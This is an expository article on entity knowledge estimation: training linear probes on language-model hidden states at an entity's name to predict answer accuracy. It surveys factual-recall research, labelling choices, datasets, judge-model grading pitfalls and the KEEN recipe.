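# Predicting how much a language model knows about an entity before it answers

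## What it means for a model to know an entity, and where that shows inside it

Entity knowledge estimation is the task of predicting, before a language model generates any text, how accurately it will answer questions about a particular person, place, organisation or work. The prediction is based only on how the model processes the name. A small classifier or regressor called a probe usually makes it from the numbers the model computes internally. The task grew out of research on how models store and retrieve facts, and took its present form in 2024.

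Predicting how much a language model knows about an entity would be useful because a model can write as fluently about a person it doesn't know as about one it does. Anthropic's researchers report an example of each in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), their series of articles on the inner workings of language models. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When the model is given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a chat, it continues with pickleball and a short description of the game. The researchers treat pickleball as a guess, since the model has no information about Batkin and a sentence like that normally ends in the name of a sport.

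The wording of an answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or invented it. We can check afterwards by comparing the answer with a reference or by sampling several answers and seeing whether they agree, but each check requires at least one full response and covers only that response. Estimating the model's knowledge from the entity's name takes a single pass over a few words, and the estimate is relevant to any question about the entity. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) suggest using such estimates to decide when to look information up, when to decline a question, and which subjects need further training.

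### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, an Italian sprinter whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him on its own. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in the larger GPT-J). The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

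Each layer works by addition:

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,i}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_{\ell,i}$ is the output of its feed-forward sublayer (often called an MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several parallel heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of what they hold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately.

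Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer writes can still be readable many layers later. A token can't attend to later tokens, so its hidden states depend only on the text up to and including that token. In "Pietro Mennea was born in", the hidden states at "nea" would be exactly the same if the rest of the sentence were about his medals.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often apply the same conversion to hidden states from intermediate layers to see which tokens already have high probability. The results are only approximate, and less accurate in early layers.

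### Probes and the figures that describe them

A probe learns to predict some property from a language model's hidden states while the language model stays frozen. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. For example, with a toy hidden state of (1.0, −0.5) and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a linear probe does well on entities it did not train on, simple arithmetic can recover the property from the hidden state, but this does not show that the language model uses the information when it answers. When the property is the share of questions about an entity that the language model gets right, the probe's output is a knowledge score.

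Pearson correlation measures how closely paired values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If three entities have knowledge scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and true accuracies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the Pearson correlation is 0.94. Spearman correlation compares only rank order, so it is exactly 1 here because both lists rise together. Neither measures whether the scores are at the right level, because halving every score would leave both correlations unchanged.

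For yes-or-no properties, the usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two entities the model knows score 0.9 and 0.4, and two it does not know score 0.5 and 0.2. These form four pairs of one known and one unknown entity. The known entity scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

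### How a model recalls a fact

Experiments on factual recall give reason to expect useful information at the name itself. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point inside GPT-2 XL where a fact comes into play, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Using a method called causal tracing, they first ran the model normally on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. Then they added random noise to the name's vectors, which hides the subject and usually spoils the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one hidden state restored from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information needed for the answer.

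Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the name, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. An effect at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model produces its answer there, but the strong effect at the last token of the name, several words earlier, was a new finding. Meng and colleagues traced the earlier effect mainly to the feed-forward sublayers, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

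Geva and colleagues then examined what those sublayers add there. They converted hidden states in GPT-2 and GPT-J into vocabulary tokens, took the top 50, and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. At the last entity token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Before any layer had acted, the average of the name's raw token vectors in GPT-2 gave a share of about 4%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention sublayers in the same way cut it by less than 30%. So the feed-forward sublayers seem to add the entity's attributes as soon as the whole name is available, whatever question follows.

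However, this count measures related words rather than true facts. GPT-2's hidden state for Iron Man favoured "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Its hidden state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, favoured "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The requested attribute still has to reach the end of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Information about the relation, the kind of fact requested, arrived in somewhat earlier layers. In 68% of GPT-2's queries, the output of at least one attention sublayer at the end of the prompt already had the eventual answer as its top token. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's hidden state. The attention heads therefore select one attribute out of many rather than simply copying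 the most prominent one.

For some relations this picking is very simple. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) replaced the model's computation between the entity's hidden state and the answer with a linear map plus a constant, using one map per relation. One map took Miles Davis to "trumpet" and was meant to work for any other musician. For 48% of the 47 relations tested, such a map reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. It failed on others, such as company chief executives, even where the model answered correctly. A map applied to the raw vector of the name did much worse, which fits the idea that the layers between that vector and the hidden state add the attributes.

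### What later work confirmed and what it changed

Geva and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues kept only the queries that their models answered correctly, so their results describe successful recall. The claim that missing facts leave a visible gap is an inference from those results. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) supply part of the missing evidence. They found a similar route in Google's Gemma 2 models, where early attention heads merge the name into its last token and later heads move attributes to the end of the prompt. They also found signals at the name's last token that separate entities the model can recall facts about from those it cannot. Strengthening the "unknown" signal weakened the attention of the heads that fetch attributes.

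The claim that facts are stored in particular feed-forward layers has held up less well. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the layers where causal tracing locates it. This matters a great deal for editing a model but less for probing one, because a probe only needs the information to pass through the hidden state it reads, wherever the weights behind it are.

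Model families also differ. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran such interventions on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the feed-forward pattern, while Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended more on attention in the earliest layers. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because severing those attention layers hardly reduced the effect in one test, and Choe and colleagues had to use a blunter test that sets the layers' outputs to zero. The early attention may instead reflect the model assembling the name from its pieces, which is how Meng and colleagues explained strong early attention in GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). The early attention that Choe and colleagues describe still acts at the last entity token, so their finding changes which sublayer matters but not the position.

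The last step of the account needs a similar amendment. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers and found that attention carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers help promote the answers.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent support in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map reproduces the model's answer 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. To find out why, they built a readout of what the model is ready to say about an entity after the neutral words "is known for", with no relation given. Across 28 relations, how highly the readout ranked the model's eventual answer correlated with how well the linear map worked (Spearman 0.74). A good part of what makes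 a fact easy to extract is therefore already in the entity's hidden state before the model is asked anything. The pattern breaks down at the extremes. The linear map does worse than the readout predicts for parents and chief executives, and better for the gender of a first name, because there are only two possible answers.

The last entity token is therefore the natural place to look. It is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name, and it is where the entity's attributes accumulate. If the name comes before the question, the hidden state there also cannot depend on which relation the user will ask about. The hidden state at the end of the prompt reflects the question too, so it is better suited to predictions about one answer than to predictions about the entity.

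### From single questions to whole entities

Researchers were predicting whether a model would answer correctly before they began to focus on names. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and recorded the share that were correct. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model's predictions separated those it mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Training changed the whole language model along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the strict sense.

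Kadavath and colleagues also raised a doubt that persists in the field, which is that a predictor of this kind might learn only how hard a question is for anyone, and nothing about the particular model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. One model's average predicted chance of success was 0.463 on questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on questions that only the other could. The difference is in the direction expected if the predictor had learned something about its own model, but it is small.

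Other researchers looked outside the model for the causes of correct answers. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), tied accuracy to the kind of relation a question asks about and to the entity's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), examined the training text and found both a correlational and a causal link between accuracy and the number of documents that mention both the entity in the question and the one in the answer.

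Gottesman and Geva combined the two lines of work. They predicted, from an entity's name alone, what share of common questions about it a model would answer correctly. They applied a linear probe to the hidden states at the last entity token, and its scores correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model.

### Familiarity, recall, popularity and expressed confidence

An entity's popularity, such as its page-view count, is measured outside the model, so it is the same for every model and does not change when further training changes what a model can answer. It is a stand-in for exposure, the number of times the entity occurs in the training text, which outsiders often cannot count because developers keep that text private.

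A model's internal state can mark a name as familiar even when the model lacks the relevant fact. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the title of one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. Anthropic's researchers found that several of the internal signals for a known entity were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and that these inhibited the signals that lead to a refusal. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

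A model may recall some facts about an entity but not others, even when the name is very familiar. George Washington's name is probably among the most familiar to any model, yet Pythia 12B, one of the models that Gottesman and Geva studied, answered only about two thirds of their 12 questions about him correctly. A knowledge score estimates the share of questions a model can answer correctly, but not which ones. In Gottesman and Geva's example, knowing that a model would be 55% truthful about Napoleon isn't enough to tell whether it can name his military academy. A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the model recalled the fact. Mallen and colleagues point out that models can guess some attributes, such as nationality, from the form of the name.

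How confident a model's wording sounds can change while its knowledge stays the same. In chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it cannot find a definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin, instead of saying that he plays pickleball. The model has the same information about Batkin in either format, but its developers trained it to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

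## Deciding what to predict and labelling the entities

A probe learns to reproduce the labels that researchers train it on, so the labels determine what its output means. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of how much a model knows about an entity. Some score what the model writes or how it ranks possible answers. Others sort entities into groups, such as known and unknown, without measuring how much the model knows about each one.

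### Scoring the model's answers

The most direct target is average accuracy. Gottesman and Geva take an entity $s$ and $n$ common questions about it, and define

$$\text{accuracy}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A knowledge score estimates this quantity. The value depends on which questions are in the set. A list of questions about an actor's parents and siblings would probably give a lower figure than a list about the actor's films.

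Gottesman and Geva also predict the accuracy of free writing. The model writes a biography, which an automatic method splits into $m$ separate claims. Each claim gets a label $v_j$ of 1 if the person's Wikipedia page supports it and 0 otherwise. The target is the share of supported claims:

$$\text{supported share}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

The biographies and labels come from FActScore, an existing measure of factual accuracy in long answers. For George Washington, Pythia 12B scored 0.74 over 35 claims, compared with 0.67 on the 12 questions. One of its errors was the claim that he attended the College of William and Mary. The two scores measure somewhat different things, because in a biography the model can leave out whatever it doesn't know, so a few safe statements can score as high as a detailed account.

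Both targets depend on what the model happens to write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})]$$

Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, and $S$ is a method of scoring an answer using the model. One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. There were two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs. Ranking the candidates by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put "BMW" first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, for a score of 0.375. A probe applied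 to the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer ordered all eight correctly.

The model therefore counts as knowing this fact fully or hardly at all, depending on $S$. On average over three models, the probe's ranking score was 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities. Averaging $K_q$ over many questions would give a target for whole entities, but it would take a lot of compute, since Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to every question. This target suits research into what a model stores. Average accuracy is better for predicting what the model will tell a user, because a fact that the model ranks first but never writes doesn't help the user.

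### Sorting entities into groups

Ferrando and colleagues sort entities into two groups instead of placing them on a scale. They prompt the model for several recorded attributes of each entity and call the entity known if at least two answers are right and unknown if none are. They discard entities with exactly one right answer. Discarding them makes it easier to find internal signals that differ between the groups, but a classifier tested only on these groups is never tested on the borderline cases it would have to classify in use.

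The cut-off is also stricter for some types of entity than for others. The dataset has three attributes for basketball players (birthplace, birth date and teams) and six for films. Suppose a model answers one question per attribute and, for both players and films, has a 30% chance of getting each attribute right, independently of the others. A player would count as known 22% of the time and a film 58% of the time.

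Labels based on fame need no answers from the model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares famous, obscure and fabricated entities in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Such labels are easy to produce and free of grading errors, but they are the same for every model. The smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes under the stricter of two grading schemes. A probe trained to separate those athletes from invented ones therefore measures familiarity, and its output should not be read as a knowledge score. Brzezinka (2026) makes the same point in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* about probes that separate real from fabricated names.

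Open-ended recognition falls between familiarity and accuracy. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, ask 36 models what they know about a named person or thing, giving a short description such as the person's job and field to settle which one they mean. The models may answer "unknown". A separate model acts as judge and decides whether each response shows real recognition. The entity's NameRank is the share of models that recognise it:

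$$\text{NameRank}(e) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{rec}_{e,m}$$

where $M$ is 36 and $\text{rec}_{e,m}$ is 1 if model $m$ recognises entity $e$ and 0 if it does not. To count as recognition, a response must state at least one specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed or taken from the description. Li and Shi prefer an open question because a single narrow one can miss what the model knows.

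NameRank averages over models, so it describes the entity more than any one model. Across 4,685 entities, differences between entities explained 56% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between models explained only 9%. To train a probe on a single model, researchers would need that model's own verdicts. Even then, a model that gives one good fact gets the same label as a model that gives fifty, so the label shows whether a model knows something about the entity but not how much.

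### The datasets

Gottesman and Geva, who call their probe KEEN, sampled 3,472 entities from PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues built. They took facts about each entity from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets of subject, relation and object, and turned the facts into questions with handwritten templates. They added 26 relations to those in PopQA, for a total of 42. To specify the kind of answer they wanted, they asked "In what city was Barack Obama born?" rather than just where he was born.

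They also collected alternative names for entities and answers, and answers at different levels of detail. A question counts as answered correctly if the response to at least one version of it contains any accepted form of the right answer. The paper gives an average of 5.3 questions per entity, although the totals for its three splits work out at about 5.5. The training set has 2,223 entities, the development set 555 and the test set 694. No entity is in more than one split, so the probe can't do well on the test set by memorising names. The biography data cover 500 people, only one of whom is also in the question training set.

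The number of entities varies a lot between relations, with 1,979 for genre and 12 for editor. In the published list, the template for place of death is a question about where the person was born, which may be a simple misprint. If the researchers used that wording, they would usually have marked correct birthplaces as wrong, which could affect up to 343 entities.

Ferrando and colleagues also took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. For cities they asked about country, population, elevation and coordinates, and for songs about artist, album, year and genre. They used half of the entities for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

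Brzezinka's first dataset covers four domains, which are athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated Polish entities, for a total of 504. The famous ones include the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the composer Fryderyk Chopin, and the obscure ones include lower-league athletes and small villages. The fabricated names follow Polish word patterns and are roughly as long as the famous ones. Every prompt asks who or what the entity is and requests a one-sentence answer. Only the athletes have labels for the accuracy of the model's answers, based on five sampled answers per athlete.

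The second dataset keeps the four domains but replaces the famous and obscure groups with a continuous range of popularity. For each domain, Brzezinka ranked entities with a Polish Wikipedia article by their page views over 12 months, divided them into deciles, and took 30 from each. The dataset contains 1,200 of these real entities and 240 fabricated names, 60 per domain. Page lookups and full-text searches screened out invented names that turned out to exist. For accuracy labels, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 240 real entities and had a language model grade them. With this range of popularity, researchers can test whether an internal score rises gradually with popularity, which they can't do by comparing only famous entities with invented ones.

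Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, started from facts in T-REx, a collection that links Wikidata triplets to sentences in Wikipedia. They chose eight relations with one right answer per subject:

- place of birth and place of death
- where a company was founded and where it has its headquarters
- a product's original broadcaster and its owner
- the music a person plays and the position a person plays in sport

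The four pairs contain 4,492 samples in total. For each real subject, a language model invented substitutes with a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names in place of the cyclist Allan Peiper. The probe's label marks the subject as real or synthetic.

The study used Pythia models, trained only on a public text collection called the Pile, so Srinivas and colleagues could look up how often a name occurs in the training text. They checked 1,000 entities per relation, half real and half synthetic. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median synthetic name between 0 and 2 times. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't confirm each label. Where the median is 2, at least half of the sampled synthetic names occurred in the training text, though some may belong to unrelated people.

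### How few questions limit a probe

Suppose a model would correctly answer half of all possible questions about an entity, and researchers ask it five. It will get at most one right about 19% of the time, which gives the entity a label of 0.2 or 0. A probe that correctly estimated 0.5 would then appear to be off by at least 0.3.

The size of this effect over a whole dataset depends on how much entities really differ. Let $p$ be the true accuracy for an entity and $n$ the number of questions, and treat the questions as independent and equally hard. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between entities:

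$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]/n}$$

For example, true accuracies might have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The mean is the average accuracy Gottesman and Geva report for Vicuna 13B on their validation entities, but the standard deviation is an assumption. The variance of $p$ is then 0.0625. The average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.45 − 0.45² − 0.25² = 0.185, which with 5.3 questions per entity adds a noise variance of about 0.0349. Reliability is therefore 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0349), or about 0.64. The expected correlation between a perfect predictor and the labels is the square root of the reliability, about 0.80.

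| Questions per entity | Label reliability | Correlation for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5.3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

KEEN's correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 are therefore better than they look, because the ceiling is about 0.80 rather than 1.0. That ceiling is only approximate. Entities with very few questions add more noise than the average number of questions per entity would imply. Related questions also carry less information than independent ones. For example, if a film's director also wrote and produced it, a single name answers three questions. But a fixed mix of easy and hard questions produces less random variation than the formula assumes, which would raise the ceiling.

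Random errors in the training labels tend to average out when a probe learns from thousands of entities, but random errors in the test labels lower the measured correlation however large the test set is. If the number of questions is limited, it makes sense to ask more about each test entity than about each training entity.

### Answers that a model can guess

Some questions are easy to answer without knowing the entity. A name can suggest a person's country and native language, and a model asked which sport someone plays can do fairly well by naming a popular one. These guesses raise the accuracy label for entities that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A probe can then score well by detecting the language of a name or the type of entity, without detecting any stored facts.

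Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 Wikidata relations by how easy they are to guess and whether they have one clear answer. They count a relation as easy to guess if there are few possible answers and many entities share them. For example, there are only about 200 national capitals, but someone's spouse could be any of billions of people. Only five relations were hard to guess and had one clear answer: spouse, child, author, manufacturer and record label. They used all except child, because it overlaps with spouse.

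By that standard, much of KEEN's question set is guessable. Genre, country of origin, occupation, country, language of a work, capital and playing position make up about 32% of the entity-relation pairs in its published list. Gekhman and colleagues did not classify citizenship, languages spoken, native language or sport, but these are also guessable, and adding them brings the share to about 43%. The list also includes the question "What color is [subj]?" for 1,044 entities. A similar number have a film director or screenwriter, so the answer may often be just whether a film is in colour or black and white.

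Removing guessable relations leaves fewer questions per entity. Without the first seven, about 3.6 would remain, and the ceiling calculated above would fall from 0.80 to about 0.74 if nothing else changed. Ferrando and colleagues require two right answers so that one lucky guess is not enough, though they acknowledge that some guesses will still get through. Li and Shi's judge gives no credit for guessable facts. When they tested this rule on fictional entities, the recognition rate was at most 0.02 for people and artifacts, but 0.06 for papers, because a descriptive title reveals part of the content.

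### Matching text and using a model as judge

Grading answers by comparing text takes the least computation, but a strict comparison rejects many correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues labelled 1,080 answers by hand and found that requiring an exact match with the reference answer identified only 19% to 40% of the correct ones, depending on the relation. A language model judge identified nearly all of them, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures come from sampling 1,000 answers per question, which produces many unusual wordings. KEEN's lists of alternative names should miss fewer correct answers, and Ferrando and colleagues accept approximate matches. But looser matching can accept wrong answers, such as when a response lists several candidates.

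The right level of detail can be a matter of opinion. If the reference birthplace is Victoria, "Australia" is true but less specific. Srinivas and colleagues had a judge give each answer two labels, one for whether it follows from the reference and one for how specific it is. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of the labels for whether an answer follows from the reference and 87.4% of the labels for specificity.

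A judge model's instructions can change the results more than its occasional mistakes do. In the first Bielik study, Brzezinka used the same judge model with a strict prompt and a more lenient one to grade answers about famous athletes. The strict prompt had no detailed grading rules and made no allowance for answers cut off at the 64-token limit, and an answer counted as wrong if the software could not read the judge's verdict. The lenient prompt required the right identity and sport and no invented major achievements, but allowed omissions and cut-off sentences.

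| Bielik model | Athletes correct out of 42, strict | Athletes correct out of 42, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

Larger models do better under both schemes, but how much each model appears to know depends heavily on which scheme is used. Some answers fail under the strict scheme because the model invented a fact, such as a world title that Lewandowski never won, and others fail because of the length limit or the grading software.

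Refusals cause a more serious problem. "I don't have information about this person" contains no false claim, so a judge asked only whether an answer is factually correct may accept it. In the second Polish study, Brzezinka found that the strict judge marked about 88% of explicit refusals as correct. This had little effect on three of the four models graded, which never refused. But Gemma-4-12B refused 533 of 1,200 requests about real entities, so roughly 470 of its answers may have counted as correct without stating any fact about the entity. Its error rate was 60% when refusals were counted as correct, but 90% among the entities it answered questions about.

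With labels like these, the less a model knows about an entity, the more likely it is to refuse and be labelled "correct", so even with a good knowledge measure, higher scores can appear to predict lower accuracy. A second judge from another developer, given the same instructions, accepted 20% of Gemma's answers, compared with 37% for the first judge, so the size of the distortion also depends on the judge.

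Other methods, by contrast, give refusals no credit. Li and Shi's judge scores a refusal as zero, and KEEN's text matching normally marks a reply such as "I'm not sure" as wrong because it contains no accepted answer. This is reasonable for predicting how often users will get a correct answer, but it can underestimate what a cautious model knows. Brzezinka recommends recording whether the model answered and, separately, whether its answers were correct.

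## Training a probe on the entity's hidden state

Once the entities have labels, researchers turn the model's processing of each name into a fixed-length list of numbers and train a probe to predict the label from that list. Gottesman and Geva's method, KEEN, runs the language model once per entity over a short text (one forward pass) and uses a linear map as the probe. Later work has changed parts of this method, but most of it still applies a linear map to a hidden state.

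### The KEEN recipe

1. Split the labelled entities into training, development and test sets, with no entity in more than one set.
2. Run the language model once on "This document describes [entity]", without generating any text.
3. Save the hidden states at the last entity token from three neighbouring layers, centred three quarters of the way up. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.
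4. Rescale each number in each layer's hidden state so that it runs from 0 for the lowest entity to 1 for the highest (min-max normalisation).
5. Average the three rescaled vectors to get one list of features.
6. Multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products, and pass the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
7. Adjust the weights to minimise the squared difference between scores and labels on the training entities.
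8. Keep the checkpoint (saved set of weights) whose scores correlate best with the labels of the development entities.

In symbols, let $h_{\ell,j}(s)$ be the $j$-th number in the hidden state after layer $\ell$, at the last token of entity $s$. Steps 4 to 6 are then

$$\hat{h}_{\ell,j}(s) = \frac{h_{\ell,j}(s) - \min_{s'} h_{\ell,j}(s')}{\max_{s'} h_{\ell,j}(s') - \min_{s'} h_{\ell,j}(s')}$$

$$z_j(s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} \hat{h}_{\ell,j}(s), \qquad \text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z(s)}}$$

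where $\theta$ is the list of learned weights.

For example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the first ranged from −2 to 2 across entities in all three layers. If an entity's first number is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in those layers, the rescaled values are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.8. Suppose its second feature is 0.3 and the weights are 2 and −3. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, and the sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.67. If the model answered 60% of the questions about this entity correctly, the squared error is about 0.005. Because the score is slightly too high and both features are positive, training on this entity lowers both weights slightly.

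A real probe has far more weights. LLaMA 2 7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and the training set has 2,223 entities, so a linear map can fit the training labels almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to other entities. Gottesman and Geva limited this overfitting by using weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and by choosing the checkpoint based on entities that the probe had not trained on. They trained with the AdamW optimiser in batches of 32 entities and tried six learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.005. For the probes on hidden states, the best rate was always 0.00001 or 0.0001. Training ran for between 100 and 3,000 rounds through the data and took 1 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

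Reusing a probe requires storing the minimum and maximum of every coordinate along with the weights, because a single new entity can't be rescaled without those two values. It is safest to compute the minimum and maximum from the training entities alone, so that no information about the test entities gets into the features. With min-max normalisation, one entity with a very unusual value also squeezes all the others into a narrow band.

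Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so the chosen checkpoint may rank entities well but score them all too high or too low. This doesn't matter for finding out which entities the model knows best, but anyone who plans to read a score of 0.6 as "about 60% correct" should also compare the checkpoints' squared error.

### The prompt

Gottesman and Geva put "This document describes" before the name to keep it out of the first position, where hidden states often have peculiarities that could affect the probe. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. If the prompt were only the name, the last token of a one-token name would also be the first token of the text, whereas the last token of "Pietro Mennea" would be the fourth. One-token names are often famous, so the probe could learn to detect position while appearing to detect knowledge.

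The question should also be worded the same way for every entity. In his first study of the Polish Bielik models, Brzezinka asked "Who is" questions about people and "What is" questions about cities, and probes trained on people did noticeably worse on cities. When he asked "What do you know about" for both cities and writers, probes transferred to cities almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.999, so most of the drop had come from the difference in wording.

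The probe is trained on names in a fixed prompt, but in a user's message, other words come before the name and change the hidden state at the name. To match the training conditions, a system would have to find the name in the message and run it separately through the fixed prompt. Gottesman and Geva assume that the name has already been identified, and they note that identifying it would add complexity and cost.

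### Which layers to read

To test their choice of layers, Gottesman and Geva trained probes on other sets of layers in two models. These probes used the vocabulary-projection features described below, which perform about as well as the hidden states. The figures are correlations with the share of questions answered correctly.

| Layers | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.50 | 0.45 |
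| One upper-middle layer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Three around three quarters (KEEN) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five upper-middle layers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last three | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Probes on upper layers clearly do better than probes on the earliest ones, but the choice among upper layers hardly matters. Averaging three layers helped in Pythia 12B and made no difference in LLaMA 2 7B, and using five didn't help further. Averaging three is therefore a low-effort precaution against choosing a single layer that works poorly.

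The result for the first three layers is perhaps the most informative in the table. At that depth the model has added few of the entity's attributes to the hidden state, yet the probe already reaches 70% to 78% of its final correlation. Much of the information it uses, such as the language the name comes from or whether it looks like a film title, must therefore be available from the pieces of the name.

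The comparison leaves out the middle of the network, with no LLaMA 2 7B layers tested between the first three and layer 19. Srinivas and colleagues tested every layer of Pythia models, also at the last entity token. They used a logistic regression (a linear map and a sigmoid trained on yes-or-no labels) to separate real names from invented ones. Their probes did best just before the middle layer, and the best AUROCs were above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. This result is compatible with KEEN because the two probes predict different things. A model could plausibly mark a name as familiar by mid-depth and keep adding attributes for several more layers.

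At the end of the prompt, the best layers are usually later. Brzezinka's second study places them at 0.64 to 0.71 of the model's depth for questions about athletes. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, predicted whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models would answer individual questions wrongly. For predictions made before the answer, the median best layer was at 0.58 of the depth for trivia, 0.69 for school mathematics and 0.83 for medical exam questions. Across model sizes, the best layer's distance from the final layer varied less than its fraction of the depth. It was 9 layers from the end in the smallest model (28 layers) and 11 in the other two (36 and 64 layers). Later layers make sense here because information about the entity has to reach the end of the prompt first. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, the contribution of attention at the last token peaked in the middle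 layers.

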